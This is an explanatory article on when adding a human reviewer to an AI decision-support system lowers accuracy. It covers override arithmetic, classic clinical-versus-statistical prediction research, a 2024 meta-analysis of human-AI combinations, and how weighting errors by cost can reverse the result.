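# When adding a human reviewer makes an AI system perform worse

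## What it means for a human reviewer to lower an AI system's performance

Hospitals, banks, courts and armed forces use AI systems to recommend decisions, and they often require a person to approve or correct each recommendation, mainly to catch the system's mistakes. But the reviewer can also reject correct recommendations, and if they reject more of these than they catch mistakes, the final decisions are worse than the system's own. *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, describes this with the German verb *verschlimmbessern*, which means to make something worse by trying to improve it. Researchers have seen it in medical diagnosis, baggage screening and face matching, among other tasks.

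A road accident in October 2018 shows the pattern in a single decision. A self-driving Waymo minivan was travelling at 21 mph in the middle of three lanes in Mountain View, California, when a car on the left began to merge into its lane. The minivan's test driver took manual control and moved right, into the path of a motorcyclist passing at 28 mph. The minivan's rear bumper struck the motorcycle and the rider went to hospital, according to the collision report quoted in Government Technology's *In Waymo Self Driving Car Crash Human Driver Was at Fault*. After each such takeover, Waymo simulates what its software would have done. In this case, according to Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018), the minivan would have slowed down, shifted slightly within its lane and hit nobody.

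The company that built the car also ran the simulation, so the result should be treated with some caution. It is still plausible, because the driver was watching the merging car and never saw the motorcycle, while the software was tracking both.

### The vocabulary

A *reviewer* is the person who sees an AI system's output and can accept, change or reject it. An *override* is a reviewer's decision to replace the AI's answer with another. The Waymo driver was a *human on the loop*, a person who watches a system act by itself and can stop it. With a *human in the loop*, the system cannot act until a person approves or decides. Many such systems are *decision-support systems*, software that recommends or ranks options and leaves the decision to a person.

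The collision-avoidance equipment in airliners works this way when it gives the pilots an instruction to carry out. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, the equipment told the crew of a Tupolev airliner to climb. The crew followed an air traffic controller's late instruction to descend instead, as FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* recounts, and hit a cargo jet whose own equipment had told its pilots to descend. (Machine-learning researchers also use "human in the loop" for something else, namely people whose feedback improves a model; Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, uses it in that sense.)

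People can reject a machine's advice more often than its accuracy warrants (*algorithm aversion*) or accept it too readily (*automation bias*). Automation bias also includes relying too readily on the absence of a warning. For example, a radiologist may stop searching a scan when the software marks nothing on it.

Both definitions are harder to apply than they look because they contain the word "warrants". *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a 2025 study, looked at doctors examining Barrett's esophagus, a condition of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In 16% of cases, the doctors disregarded correct AI suggestions and reached a wrong diagnosis. The study gives algorithm aversion as the most probable factor. That may be right, but doctors who override the AI for good reasons will also be wrong some of the time, and a count of wrong overrides doesn't distinguish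 those cases from aversion.

Automation bias raises the same difficulty, because a physician who repeats an AI's error might have made it without the AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised simulation from 2026, examined consultations in which the AI's diagnosis was wrong. Physicians who could see that diagnosis gave it themselves in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), while physicians from whom it was hidden gave the same wrong diagnosis in 19 of 47 (40%). The difference suggests automation bias, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

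### Worse than the AI, or worse than the person?

Whether adding a human made things worse depends on the comparison, and two are common. The first compares the *human-AI combination*, judged by the final decision the person and system reach together, with the *AI-alone baseline*, which is how the system would have performed if its output had gone through unchanged. The second compares the combination with the same person working without the AI. People frequently confuse these comparisons, and their results often differ.

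In the 2025 randomised trial *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians worked through diagnostic cases. Those using conventional resources scored 75%, those who received the AI's opinion before forming their own scored 85%, and those who received it afterwards scored 82%. The AI alone scored 87%. Access to the AI clearly helped the clinicians, but there was no sign that adding clinicians improved on the AI alone. The AI's lead over the two combinations was small and not statistically significant.

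*Augmentation* means that the human and AI together do better than the human alone, whether or not they beat the AI alone. This trial found augmentation. *Synergy* means that the combination does better than both the human alone and the AI alone. A hospital deciding whether to buy the software needs to know whether doctors do better with it than without it. If it already has the software and is deciding whether a doctor must sign off on every output, it needs to compare the combination with the AI alone.

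In-Mind argues that older research on decision support paid too little attention to how well the AI performs alone, because it worried chiefly about people following faulty machines. That worry made sense when the machines were poor, but as they improve, more of the problem comes from people disagreeing with a machine that is right. Tong summarises the newer literature, including the pooled experiments, as showing that combinations of humans and AI tend to perform worse than the AI alone on judgements and decisions, and to do better in creating content.

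### The override arithmetic

For a yes-or-no decision, whether a reviewer helps depends on three quantities. Let *a* be the probability that the AI is right, *c* the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of its right answers that the reviewer overturns.

The final decision can be right in two ways. Either the AI was right and the reviewer left it alone, which has probability *a*(1 − *w*), or the AI was wrong and the reviewer fixed it, which has probability (1 − *a*)*c*. Adding these and rearranging gives

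accuracy of the combination = *a* + (1 − *a*)*c* − *aw*.

The middle term is what the reviewer adds and the last term is what the reviewer destroys. The reviewer therefore helps only while (1 − *a*)*c* is larger than *aw*, which is the same as saying

*a* < *c* / (*c* + *w*).

Suppose a reviewer catches half of the AI's errors (*c* = 0.5) and overturns one in ten of its right answers (*w* = 0.1). That is a rather good reviewer, five times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. The break-even point is 0.5/0.6, or about 83%. Over 100 decisions, this happens:

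| AI alone, right answers | Errors corrected | Right answers overturned | Combination, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 15 | 7 | 78 |
| 80 | 10 | 8 | 82 |
| 90 | 5 | 9 | 86 |
| 95 | 2.5 | 9.5 | 88 |
| 99 | 0.5 | 9.9 | 89.6 |

The reviewer behaves the same way in every row. Only the numbers of AI errors to catch and right answers to spoil change. Each ten-point rise in the AI's accuracy raises the accuracy of the final decisions by only four points. That accuracy can never exceed 90%, because the reviewer would overturn a tenth of even a perfect AI's answers.

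The formula also gives sensible results at the extremes. If a reviewer accepts everything, *c* and *w* are both zero, and the combination scores the same as the AI. If a reviewer ignores the AI and is right 75% of the time, whether or not the AI is right, then *c* is 0.75, *w* is 0.25, and the combination scores 75% however good the AI becomes. The table's 86% for a 90% system is higher than that person's unaided 75% but lower than the AI's score, which matches the pattern in the trial.

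A mammography experiment by Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, provides real values of *c* and *w*. Four radiologists each reviewed the scans of 220 women after a first reading by either an AI system or another radiologist. Across both kinds of first reading, the first reader was right about 1,314 of 1,760 breasts, or 75%. The reviewers corrected 213 of the 446 errors (*c* ≈ 0.48) and overturned 68 of the right answers (*w* ≈ 0.05), raising accuracy to 83%. They clearly helped, even though the 68 included 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked.

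With those rates, the break-even point is about 90%. If the same radiologists reviewed a first reader that was right 95% of the time and kept the same habits, the final accuracy would be about 92.5%. This is an extrapolation. Half the first readings were human, and the researchers had deliberately included a high proportion of cancers, which may have made everyone more vigilant than in ordinary screening.

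### Will the reviewer stay fixed?

Reviewers may adapt as the system gets better, and if *c* rises or *w* falls, the break-even point rises too. But the required change is large. For a system that is right 95% of the time, a reviewer who catches half the errors improves performance only if they overturn less than about 2.6% of the right answers. For a system that is right 99% of the time, the limit is about 0.5%. A reviewer who overturns more than about 5.3% of the 95% system's right answers lowers its performance even if they catch every error.

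Trusting the AI more in general is not enough either. If the reviewer in the table becomes half as willing to override any answer, *c* drops to 0.25 and *w* to 0.05. The reviewer then lowers the 90% system's accuracy by two points instead of four, but the break-even point stays at 83% because it depends only on the ratio of *c* to *w*. To raise it, the reviewer has to get better at telling the AI's wrong answers from its right ones.

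Reviewers may not learn this from experience. In two experiments reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians treated fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly sorted into high and low sensitivity to a medicine. The physicians struggled to learn that the AI was wrong, even though the treatment results gave them enough information to discover it. The value of *c* might also fall as systems improve, if developers remove the conspicuous errors and leave the subtle ones. But presentation can shift these numbers too. Sossavi and colleagues found that telling reviewers whether the first reading came from an AI or a colleague raised the odds of a correct final decision by a factor of about 1.6, for first readings of equal correctness.

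When a task has more than two possible answers, a reviewer who overrides the AI can replace one wrong answer with another. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a reader study from October 2026, reports that clinicians who had first disagreed with the AI rejected its recommendation 104 times, and their final diagnosis was right in only 33 of those cases. In a yes-or-no task, the AI would have been right in the other 71. Because there were several ear diseases to choose from, the clinician and the AI may both have been wrong in some of those cases, so 71 is an upper limit on the number of correct recommendations the clinicians rejected.

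Some errors are also more harmful than others. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports on 260,739 examinations in which radiologists had AI support. Of the examinations the AI tagged as normal, 8,032 still went to a consensus meeting of radiologists, which led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses. If every error counts equally, these recalls made the results worse, because 1,885 of the women recalled had no confirmed cancer. But the recalls were worthwhile if missing one cancer is worse than about 94 needless recalls.

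The formula can account for this. If correcting an error is worth *k* times as much as preserving a right answer, the break-even point becomes *kc*/(*kc* + *w*). For the reviewer in the table, a *k* of 10 raises it from 83% to 98%. Somebody has to choose *k*, because it can't be derived from accuracy figures.

### Meehl and the broken leg

The problem predates modern AI. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared clinical prediction, in which an expert mentally weighs information about a person to make a forecast, with statistical prediction, in which a fixed formula combines the information. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two, and in every one the formula did at least as well as the experts.

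Later reviews found much the same. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, put the number of studies at close to 140, with only a handful of exceptions. In one of their examples, Pennsylvania parole interviewers rated inmates on their prospects and dangerousness. None of the ratings predicted what the parolees did over the following year (the largest correlation was 0.06), while a formula with three variables reached a modest 0.22. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average than clinical judgement. The formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, so a rough tie was common.

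Most of that literature compares experts with formulas. Dawes and colleagues also describe the case relevant here, in which experts see the formula's output and can try to improve on it. In one experiment, people had to pick the winners of a baseball award, and the experimenters told them, truthfully, that choosing the player from the higher-placed team was right 70% of the time. Always following the rule would have produced 14 correct answers. People who knew baseball well and people who didn't both averaged fewer, and the more knowledgeable group did worse, apparently because they used the rule less. Experts given a simple rule for distinguishing neurosis from psychosis were also less accurate than the rule alone. Dawes and colleagues concede that researchers had tested this arrangement in only a few settings.

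Meehl knew that a formula can leave out a decisive fact, and people still cite his example. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but you then learn that the professor has just broken a leg. No sensible person would still rely on the formula. The broken leg is *private information*, meaning information that the reviewer has and the system does not.

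The example is so convincing because it takes little judgement. A broken leg is hard to mistake, and its effect on the evening's plans is close to certain, so overrides of this kind have a *w* near zero. Problems arise when experts treat weaker evidence as though it were a broken leg. In a 1989 article in *Science*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to override predictions find too many exceptions, and that their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones, which in the notation above means that *aw* exceeds (1 − *a*)*c*.

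Human reviewers do sometimes have useful information that the system lacks, particularly in medicine. In a 1993 chapter, Dawes and colleagues cite a study in which an intensive-care doctor made better predictions than the APACHE-II scoring system. The doctor had met and examined the patients, while the system had no access to what an examination might reveal. But this advantage may not last, because designers can add a missing fact to a formula once they know it matters. By the time the chapter went to press, a successor, APACHE-III, was already predicting better than doctors which intensive-care patients would survive to leave hospital.

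## How the effect is measured and what the pooled experiments show

An experiment that tests whether a reviewer lowers a system's performance needs three arms, all scored on the same task: people working alone, the AI alone, and people working with the AI. The AI arm is usually the easiest, since the experimenter only has to run the system on the test cases and score its answers, but many studies omit it. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, pools 23 studies of clinicians reading scans with and without AI. With AI, the clinicians found 79% of cancers instead of 66%, and correctly cleared 87% of cancer-free cases instead of 82%, although the overall improvement was not statistically significant. Without an AI arm, this comparison can't show whether adding the clinicians improved or worsened the AI's performance.

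### Ways to run the experiment

The experimenter has to choose when the reviewer sees the AI's answer. If it is on the screen from the start, the experimenter can't tell what the reviewer would have concluded without it. Asking for a judgement before showing the answer reveals every change of mind, but it also makes reviewers commit early, which real software rarely does. The clinicians' trial described above, *From Tool to Teammate*, tested both orders. The three-point difference in favour of seeing the AI's opinion first could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.22).

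An experiment can have the same people work both alone and with the AI, or assign different people to each condition. Using the same people prevents differences in ability from affecting the comparison. But people improve with practice and do worse as they tire, so the order of the conditions can distort the result. Using different people avoids this but takes more participants to detect an effect of the same size.

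In a laboratory, the experimenter knows the right answers and can run all three arms. In real work, such as in a hospital or a command post, the rule that requires a reviewer usually means the AI never acts alone, so its score has to come from a simulation, as with the Waymo minivan, or from records. Those records are often incomplete because the right answer becomes known for only some of the decisions (the next section returns to this).

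Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, coded the designs behind the 370 results in the meta-analysis that most of this section covers. All 370 came from laboratory or online settings. In 236, participants saw the AI's output while deciding, and in 114 they made a first judgement without it. In 368, the software only offered one or more solutions. In the other two, it carried out its own solution unless the person vetoed it. The pooled experiments therefore provide plenty of evidence about a human in the loop but almost none about a human on the loop.

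### Hedges' g

One experiment might measure the percentage of tumours found, another the error in a house-price estimate. To pool them, researchers need a common scale, and the usual one is an effect size called Hedges' *g*. In its basic form it is

*g* = *J* × (average score of the combination − average score of the baseline) / *s*,

where *s* is the standard deviation of participants' scores, a measure of how much people differ from one another. *J* is a correction for small samples, which otherwise exaggerate effects. With 50 participants in two groups it is about 0.98, so it changes little. A negative *g* means that the combination did worse than the baseline. By convention, a *g* of around 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

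If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a *g* of −0.23 means that the combination scored about 2.3 points below the baseline. If their accuracy varied less, with a standard deviation of five points, the same *g* would mean a loss of about 1.2 points. Converting a *g* into errors or lives therefore requires going back to the original experiment.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

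Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, set their rules for choosing studies before they began. A paper had to describe an original experiment in which people and an AI system worked on a task together, and report a score for each of the three arms. It also had to give the number of participants and the spread of their scores, or enough information to work these out. The researchers searched three databases for work published between January 2020 and June 2023, and accepted only peer-reviewed papers in English. If a paper showed its results only in a graph, they wrote to its authors, and if nobody answered they used software to read the values off the graph.

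The search found 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. These described 106 experiments, which yielded 370 effect sizes because many experiments had several versions or measures. Results from the same experiment tend to resemble each other, so the statistical model grouped them by experiment instead of treating them all as independent.

| Comparison | Effect sizes | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
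|---|---|---|---|
| Combination against the better of human and AI | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Combination against the human alone | 370 | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the AI alone | 370 | +0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
| Against the better, where the AI was stronger | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Against the better, where the human was stronger | 121 | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Against the better, deciding | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
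| Against the better, creating | 34 | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

So the average experiment found augmentation but no synergy.

The −0.23 compares the human-AI combination with whichever of the two did better alone. In about a third of the results that was the human, so the figure isn't quite a measure of how much a human worsens an AI system's performance. Compared with the AI alone, the combination did slightly better, with an average effect of +0.30 in the supplementary tables of Vaccaro and colleagues, but the difference was not significant. MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, an article about the study, reports that the combination did not outperform the AI on its own, which is right only in the sense that the advantage could be due to chance.

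The +0.30 is an average of two situations. The combination beat the AI by 2.20 standard deviations when the human was stronger than the AI, but did worse than the AI by 0.53 when the AI was stronger. An institution is unlikely to consider running a system unsupervised if its own staff do the job better, so the loss of about half a standard deviation is the relevant figure in most disputes about requiring a reviewer. With the ten-point spread used above, that loss would be about five percentage points of accuracy.

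The main result is fairly robust. When the researchers left out one experiment at a time, the estimate stayed between −0.28 and −0.19, and when they removed 11 outlying results it was −0.25. They found no sign that journals had favoured papers reporting synergy, but they did find signs of bias towards papers reporting gains over humans alone, so the +0.64 may be too high. Gains over humans alone were also larger in experiments that used the same people in both arms (0.74) than in those that used different people in each (0.52). Practice could explain some of this difference, if people often did the task without AI first.

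The results vary widely around the average. Sampling error could not explain about 98% of the variation between effect sizes in the synergy comparison. Of the 315 results that measured accuracy on decision tasks, the human-AI combination did worse than the better of the two alone in 175 and better in 140, so predicting a particular case from the average alone would be little more accurate than guessing.

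Some of the variation is related to the type of task. Combinations showed larger losses in yes-or-no decisions (−0.53) and numerical estimates (−0.81), and a small gain in choices among several categories (+0.11, not significant). The yes-or-no result matters because approving or rejecting a recommendation is usually that kind of decision. But the AI's performance also differed across types of task, and the analysis looked at one feature at a time, so it can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the AI's performance.

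The difference between decision and creative tasks was statistically significant, although the gain in creative tasks was not significant by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creative work divides more naturally. A person supplies the idea for an illustration and the AI fills in the detail, whereas in most decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision and the person then had the last word. A reviewer who signs off on AI recommendations has the same role as the person in those decision experiments. Malone told MIT Sloan that giving up on combining people and AI would be the wrong lesson. The figures give some support to that view for drafting text or designing images, but less for approval steps.

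### Fake reviews and woodpeckers

The strongest predictor of synergy was whether the human or the AI did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023). About 25 online workers did each version of the task, judging 30 items each. The researchers simulated the AI by choosing its answers in advance, so that 22 of the 30 (73%) were right.

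In one task, the workers had to pick out fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. People with the AI were right 69% of the time, a large improvement but still four points below the AI alone. In another task, the workers identified birds. People alone scored 81% and people with the AI scored 90%, well above what either people or the AI scored alone.

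Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust an AI's answer to it. This is plausible and fits the break-even rule from the previous section, since a skilled reviewer should catch more errors and overrule fewer correct answers. The pattern at least rules out the idea that the human and AI's combined score is just an average of their separate scores, because an average can never be higher than both.

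The contrast is less clean, though, because the 69% and the 90% appear to come from workers who were also warned about the kinds of item on which the AI did badly. Workers who saw the AI's answers without these warnings were worse than unaided people at telling red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers, because they trusted the AI on birds they could have identified themselves. Outperforming the AI also evidently doesn't guarantee a gain from its help. In a third task, classifying satellite photographs, people alone scored about 90%, far above the AI, but its help made no significant difference to their accuracy.

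The fake-review workers could also have done far better than either people or the AI alone. They were warned about ten of the 30 reviews, in two groups on which the AI was right only 40% and 20% of the time. Each review was either real or fake, so reversing a wrong answer would make it right. A worker who reversed the AI's answer on those ten reviews and accepted it on the other 20 would have got 26 of the 30 right. That is 87%, or 14 points above the AI alone. The workers actually scored four points below the AI.

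### Is the better of the two a fair baseline?

A combination that greatly improves on the human but falls slightly short of the AI still counts as a failure of synergy. The comparison with the better of the two may also involve an option that an institution doesn't have, because it doesn't know in advance which is better or because the law forbids it to use the AI alone. If an experimenter measures two averages and uses the higher one as the baseline, the baseline will tend to be slightly too high, because the choice favours whichever average was raised by chance. This bias matters most when the two are close, so it probably explains little of the −0.54 in experiments where the AI was stronger.

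Vaccaro and colleagues reply that people who see promise in combining humans and AI generally mean that the combination will outperform either one alone, since otherwise one could use whichever is better. They accept that the comparison with humans alone is the useful one where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation.

Improving on the human alone is a low bar, however, as one of the paper's referees pointed out. An earlier version of the paper called such an improvement "weak synergy", and the referee objected, in a report published in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, that the same could be said of Google, Word or Photoshop. The researchers renamed it "augmentation". Whether to add a reviewer still depends on the comparison with the AI alone. When the AI outperforms the human, this is also the comparison with the better of the two, so the objection doesn't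 apply.

### Short tasks and inexperienced reviewers

The pooled experiments don't closely resemble real work. The typical participant made 30 judgements in a single session, with no practice beforehand. Only 141 of the 370 results came from experiments known to have paid people for performance. A radiologist or an air-defence operator may use the same system for years and has much stronger reasons to judge correctly. Vaccaro and colleagues concede that their results apply only to the tasks, procedures and participants that researchers chose.

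The pooled estimate against the better party was −0.23 for both experts and non-experts, so the data don't support the version of this objection that experts would do better than the mostly amateur participants. Paid online workers did somewhat worse than other participants (−0.29 against −0.14), but the difference was not significant.

Even experts have less information in an experiment than they would at work. A doctor who judges a set of images on a screen can't examine the patient, ask a colleague or remember last year's visit. These are the main sources of private information, which is the best reason for having a reviewer. So the experiments probably give a decent estimate of how well people use advice when they and the AI see much the same evidence, but a worse estimate of what people contribute when they see more than the AI does.

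### Newer systems

The studies in the 2024 meta-analysis appeared before the middle of 2023, and AI has improved a lot since. Within the data, the results improved over time, from −0.56 for papers from 2020 to −0.47 for 2021, about zero for 2022 and +0.11 for 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues call this a potential sign of progress, but the later experiments may instead have used AI that was weaker compared with the participants. That would explain why the combination's result against the AI alone rose from −0.21 in 2020 to +0.82 in 2022 and was +0.67 in 2023, while its lead over humans alone hardly changed until 2023.

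A newer analysis by the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*) deals with the objection more directly. It covers only experiments with generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. As of October 26, 2026, it included 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier study. People with AI again did better than people alone (effect size 0.53) but worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone (effect size −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

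The second figure rests on much less evidence, because only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone. Eight of the 54 were outliers, and without them the loss is 0.20. The experiments that tested the AI alone may also differ from the rest.

AI agents did nearly all the work of *AutoAnalysis*, including finding the papers, reading them and extracting the numbers, which gives some reason for caution. In a commentary on an earlier test of eight language models, Macnamara (2026) notes that the models' accuracy in extracting data from studies ranged from high to low depending on the variable. The checks on *AutoAnalysis* were encouraging but small. A second AI system, from a different developer, checked the numbers from 30 papers and found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers also checked 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check.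 Extraction errors would have to be common and mostly in the same direction to turn a loss of 0.35 into a gain.

Because peer review takes time, many of these experiments probably used models much weaker than those of late 2026. Newer models would not necessarily improve the case for human reviewers, because AI would outperform people on more tasks, and on such tasks the human-AI combination did worse than the AI alone.

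*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) is one good counterexample. It analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People alone got 55.5% right and GPT-4o alone got 71%. Together they did better than either did alone, even though the model was clearly stronger. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points. Even Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that got only 39% right alone, raised it by 16.

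People in this experiment could question the model, supply missing steps and challenge its answers, whereas a reviewer typically receives a finished recommendation. Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to a second set of data, in which 1,621 people received one-way advice with an explanation and no chance to reply. On average, people with this advice outperformed both people working alone and the AI alone. But on every question the AI got wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than people who worked without it. For one of the three tasks, a set of law-school admission questions, the apparent synergy disappeared once the analysis accounted for the possibility that different questions might have given a different result.

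### Did the participants have a chance to learn?

People can't learn when to trust a system if they never find out whether it was right. Berger and colleagues reviewed the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten included a version in which participants learned the correct answers during the task. They argue that researchers have been testing people under conditions that make learning very hard, and that this partly explains the poor average result.

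Their reanalysis gives the idea some support. The combination's result against the better party was −0.17 without feedback and +0.12 with it. Neither figure was clearly different from zero, and the interval for the estimated difference between them (0.34) just included zero. The contrast was larger in experiments where the AI also explained its answers. In those, the combination showed a loss of 0.31 without feedback and a gain of 0.30 with it, although the interval for the gain ran from −0.18 to 0.48. This may be because an explanation makes an answer more persuasive whether or not the answer is right, and people need to see some outcomes before they can tell good explanations from bad ones.

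The evidence for a gain with both explanations and feedback is thin. It rests on 24 effect sizes, and no experiment in the set randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. At least 36 of the 98 results with feedback come from a 2021 paper by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, which reported the experiments on one-way advice that Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed. So the participants whose accuracy suffered wherever the AI erred had been getting feedback. Riedl and Weidmann found that these participants achieved only 21% to 38% of the improvement possible if they had always picked the right answer when they or the AI had it.

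Physicians in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues could see how their patients fared and still had trouble noticing that the AI was wrong. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that feedback helps only if it is prompt, accurate and connected to something people can observe. In three experiments with detailed enough data, they found that people learned to follow a better-performing AI only where they had such feedback. They also note that most studies report an average over the whole session, which mixes early mistakes with whatever people had learned by the end. The obvious next step is an experiment that randomises the feedback.

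Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) raise a related but more fundamental criticism in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*. They ask whether a perfectly rational participant could have found the best answer from what the experimenter provided. Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast says rain has not made a mistake if the day turns out dry. To call a decision biased, a researcher has to compare it with the best decision available on the information given, and the participant has to know how it will be scored. Of 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that claimed to find flawed human judgement, only ten met this standard in any condition.

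In the fake-review experiment, Cabrera and colleagues told workers that the AI was 90% accurate, but it was right on 73% of the items they saw. Workers who relied on it too heavily were partly believing what the instructions had told them.

This is a serious problem for claims about *why* people do badly, and it applies to many of the studies in the sections that follow. It casts less doubt on the measured loss, because accuracy is just as low if the people who reduced it were reasoning well from poor information. But it is uncertain whether the loss would persist among staff who had been told honestly how often, and on which cases, their system fails.

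### When counting errors gives the wrong sign

Another referee raised what may be the most important objection. Institutions keep people in high-stakes decisions largely because they fear rare, disastrous mistakes, which barely affect average performance. The referee writes in Nature Human Behaviour's review file that in programming "even errors at a 1% or 0.1% rate can cripple software systems". The version under review covered only 25 papers, and the editors asked for a broader analysis and a response to this objection.

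The researchers expanded the analysis to 74 papers. They also added a passage on rare errors, in which they agreed that a human may be worth having even if the AI is more accurate on average, and recommended measures that weight errors by their severity. They did not reanalyse the experiments this way, and could hardly have done so, because a participant who judges 30 cases has about a 3% chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 1,000 cases.

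An invented example shows how much the choice of measure matters. An air-defence system follows 1,000 tracks, each the radar record of one moving object, and 100 of them are hostile. The AI misses 5 hostile tracks and wrongly engages 9 harmless ones. A reviewer, who must approve each engagement, stops 6 of the 9 wrong engagements but also 15 of the 95 right ones.

| | Hostile tracks missed | Harmless tracks engaged | Total errors |
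|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| AI with reviewer | 20 | 3 | 23 |

By a count of errors, the reviewer has made the system worse. Its accuracy falls from 98.6% to 97.7%, and a meta-analysis based on accuracy would record this as a loss. Weighing the errors by their cost, as with the mammography recalls, can reverse that. Suppose that wrongly engaging a harmless aircraft is *k* times as bad as missing a hostile one. The AI alone then does 5 + 9*k* units of harm, and the AI with the reviewer does 20 + 3*k*. The reviewer is worth having if

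5 + 9*k* > 20 + 3*k*,

which means *k* > 2.5. If the harmless tracks are airliners and the hostile ones are cheap reconnaissance drones, *k* is far above that, and the reviewer is plainly a good idea. If the hostile tracks are missiles heading for a crowded ship and the harmless ones are decoys or stray drones, *k* may be well below 1, and the same reviewer with the same habits is a danger to the crew.

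The proportion of hostile tracks can also reverse the result, even when every error counts the same. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 tracks are hostile, and the AI and the reviewer keep the same error rates. The AI alone makes about 10.4 errors on average, nearly all of them wrong engagements. The reviewer stops about 6.6 of these and blocks only 1.5 correct engagements, so the total falls to about 5.3. Experimenters often include an unrealistically high share of the rare cases, as in the mammography experiment described earlier, because they would otherwise need thousands of trials. This makes a reviewer whose main job is to stop false alarms from leading to action look less useful than they would be in practice, provided they stay as alert when hostile tracks are rare.

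## Reviewers who overrule correct recommendations

The pooled experiments show how much, on average, people reduce the accuracy of an AI system that outperforms them, but not how they reduce it. The most direct way is by overriding correct recommendations.

Reviewers usually override a system because they think they have information it lacks. Sometimes they are right, as in Meehl's example of the professor with a broken leg. But the freedom to act on that information also lets reviewers act on a hunch, a prejudice or a recent bad experience. Overrides improve the results only if the extra information helps more than the added noise and bias hurt.

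### What an adjustment has to achieve

The break-even rule from the first section expresses this condition for yes-or-no decisions. The condition takes a different form for the many systems that forecast a quantity, such as next month's sales, and have a reviewer adjust the number.

Let *u* be the amount by which the true value exceeds the machine's forecast. Suppose that *u* averages zero and has variance σ², which is then also the machine's average squared error. The reviewer changes the forecast by

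*βu* + *b* + *e*,

where *β* is the share of the machine's error that private information lets the reviewer correct, *b* is a constant bias such as habitual optimism, and *e* is random noise with variance ν², unrelated to *u*. The average squared error after the change is

(1 − *β*)²σ² + *b*² + ν²,

which is smaller than σ² only if

(2*β* − *β*²)σ² > *b*² + ν².

The left side is the value of the reviewer's private information, and the right side is the error that discretion adds. Suppose the machine is typically off by about 10 units (σ = 10) and the reviewer can correct a fifth of each miss (*β* = 0.2). The information alone would cut the average squared error from 100 to 64. A bias of 3 units and noise of 4 add 9 + 16 = 25, for a total of 89, so the reviewer still helps. With noise of 6, the total is 109 and the reviewer makes the system perform worse.

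A reviewer's effect also depends on how accurate the machine is. If a better machine typically misses by only 5 units, a reviewer with a bias of 3 and noise of 4 raises its average squared error from 25 to 41.

### Seeing the machine make mistakes

People may also override a system because they have stopped trusting it. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which participants saw an algorithm make forecasts, saw a human make them, saw both, or saw neither. In some experiments, the task was to predict business students' performance from their applications. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the algorithm's future forecasts or the human's.

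Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had seen an algorithm at work had less confidence in it and chose it less often than people who had not, even when they had just watched it beat a human. The researchers attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

A reviewer at work who learns the outcomes will also notice some of the system's mistakes, since even a system that is right 95% of the time makes five in every 100 cases. This seems to conflict with the argument by Berger and colleagues that people need feedback to learn when to trust a system. But participants in the aversion experiments had to choose one forecaster for everything that followed, so they couldn't use what they had seen to follow the algorithm only in some cases. Feedback might still help people who decide case by case.

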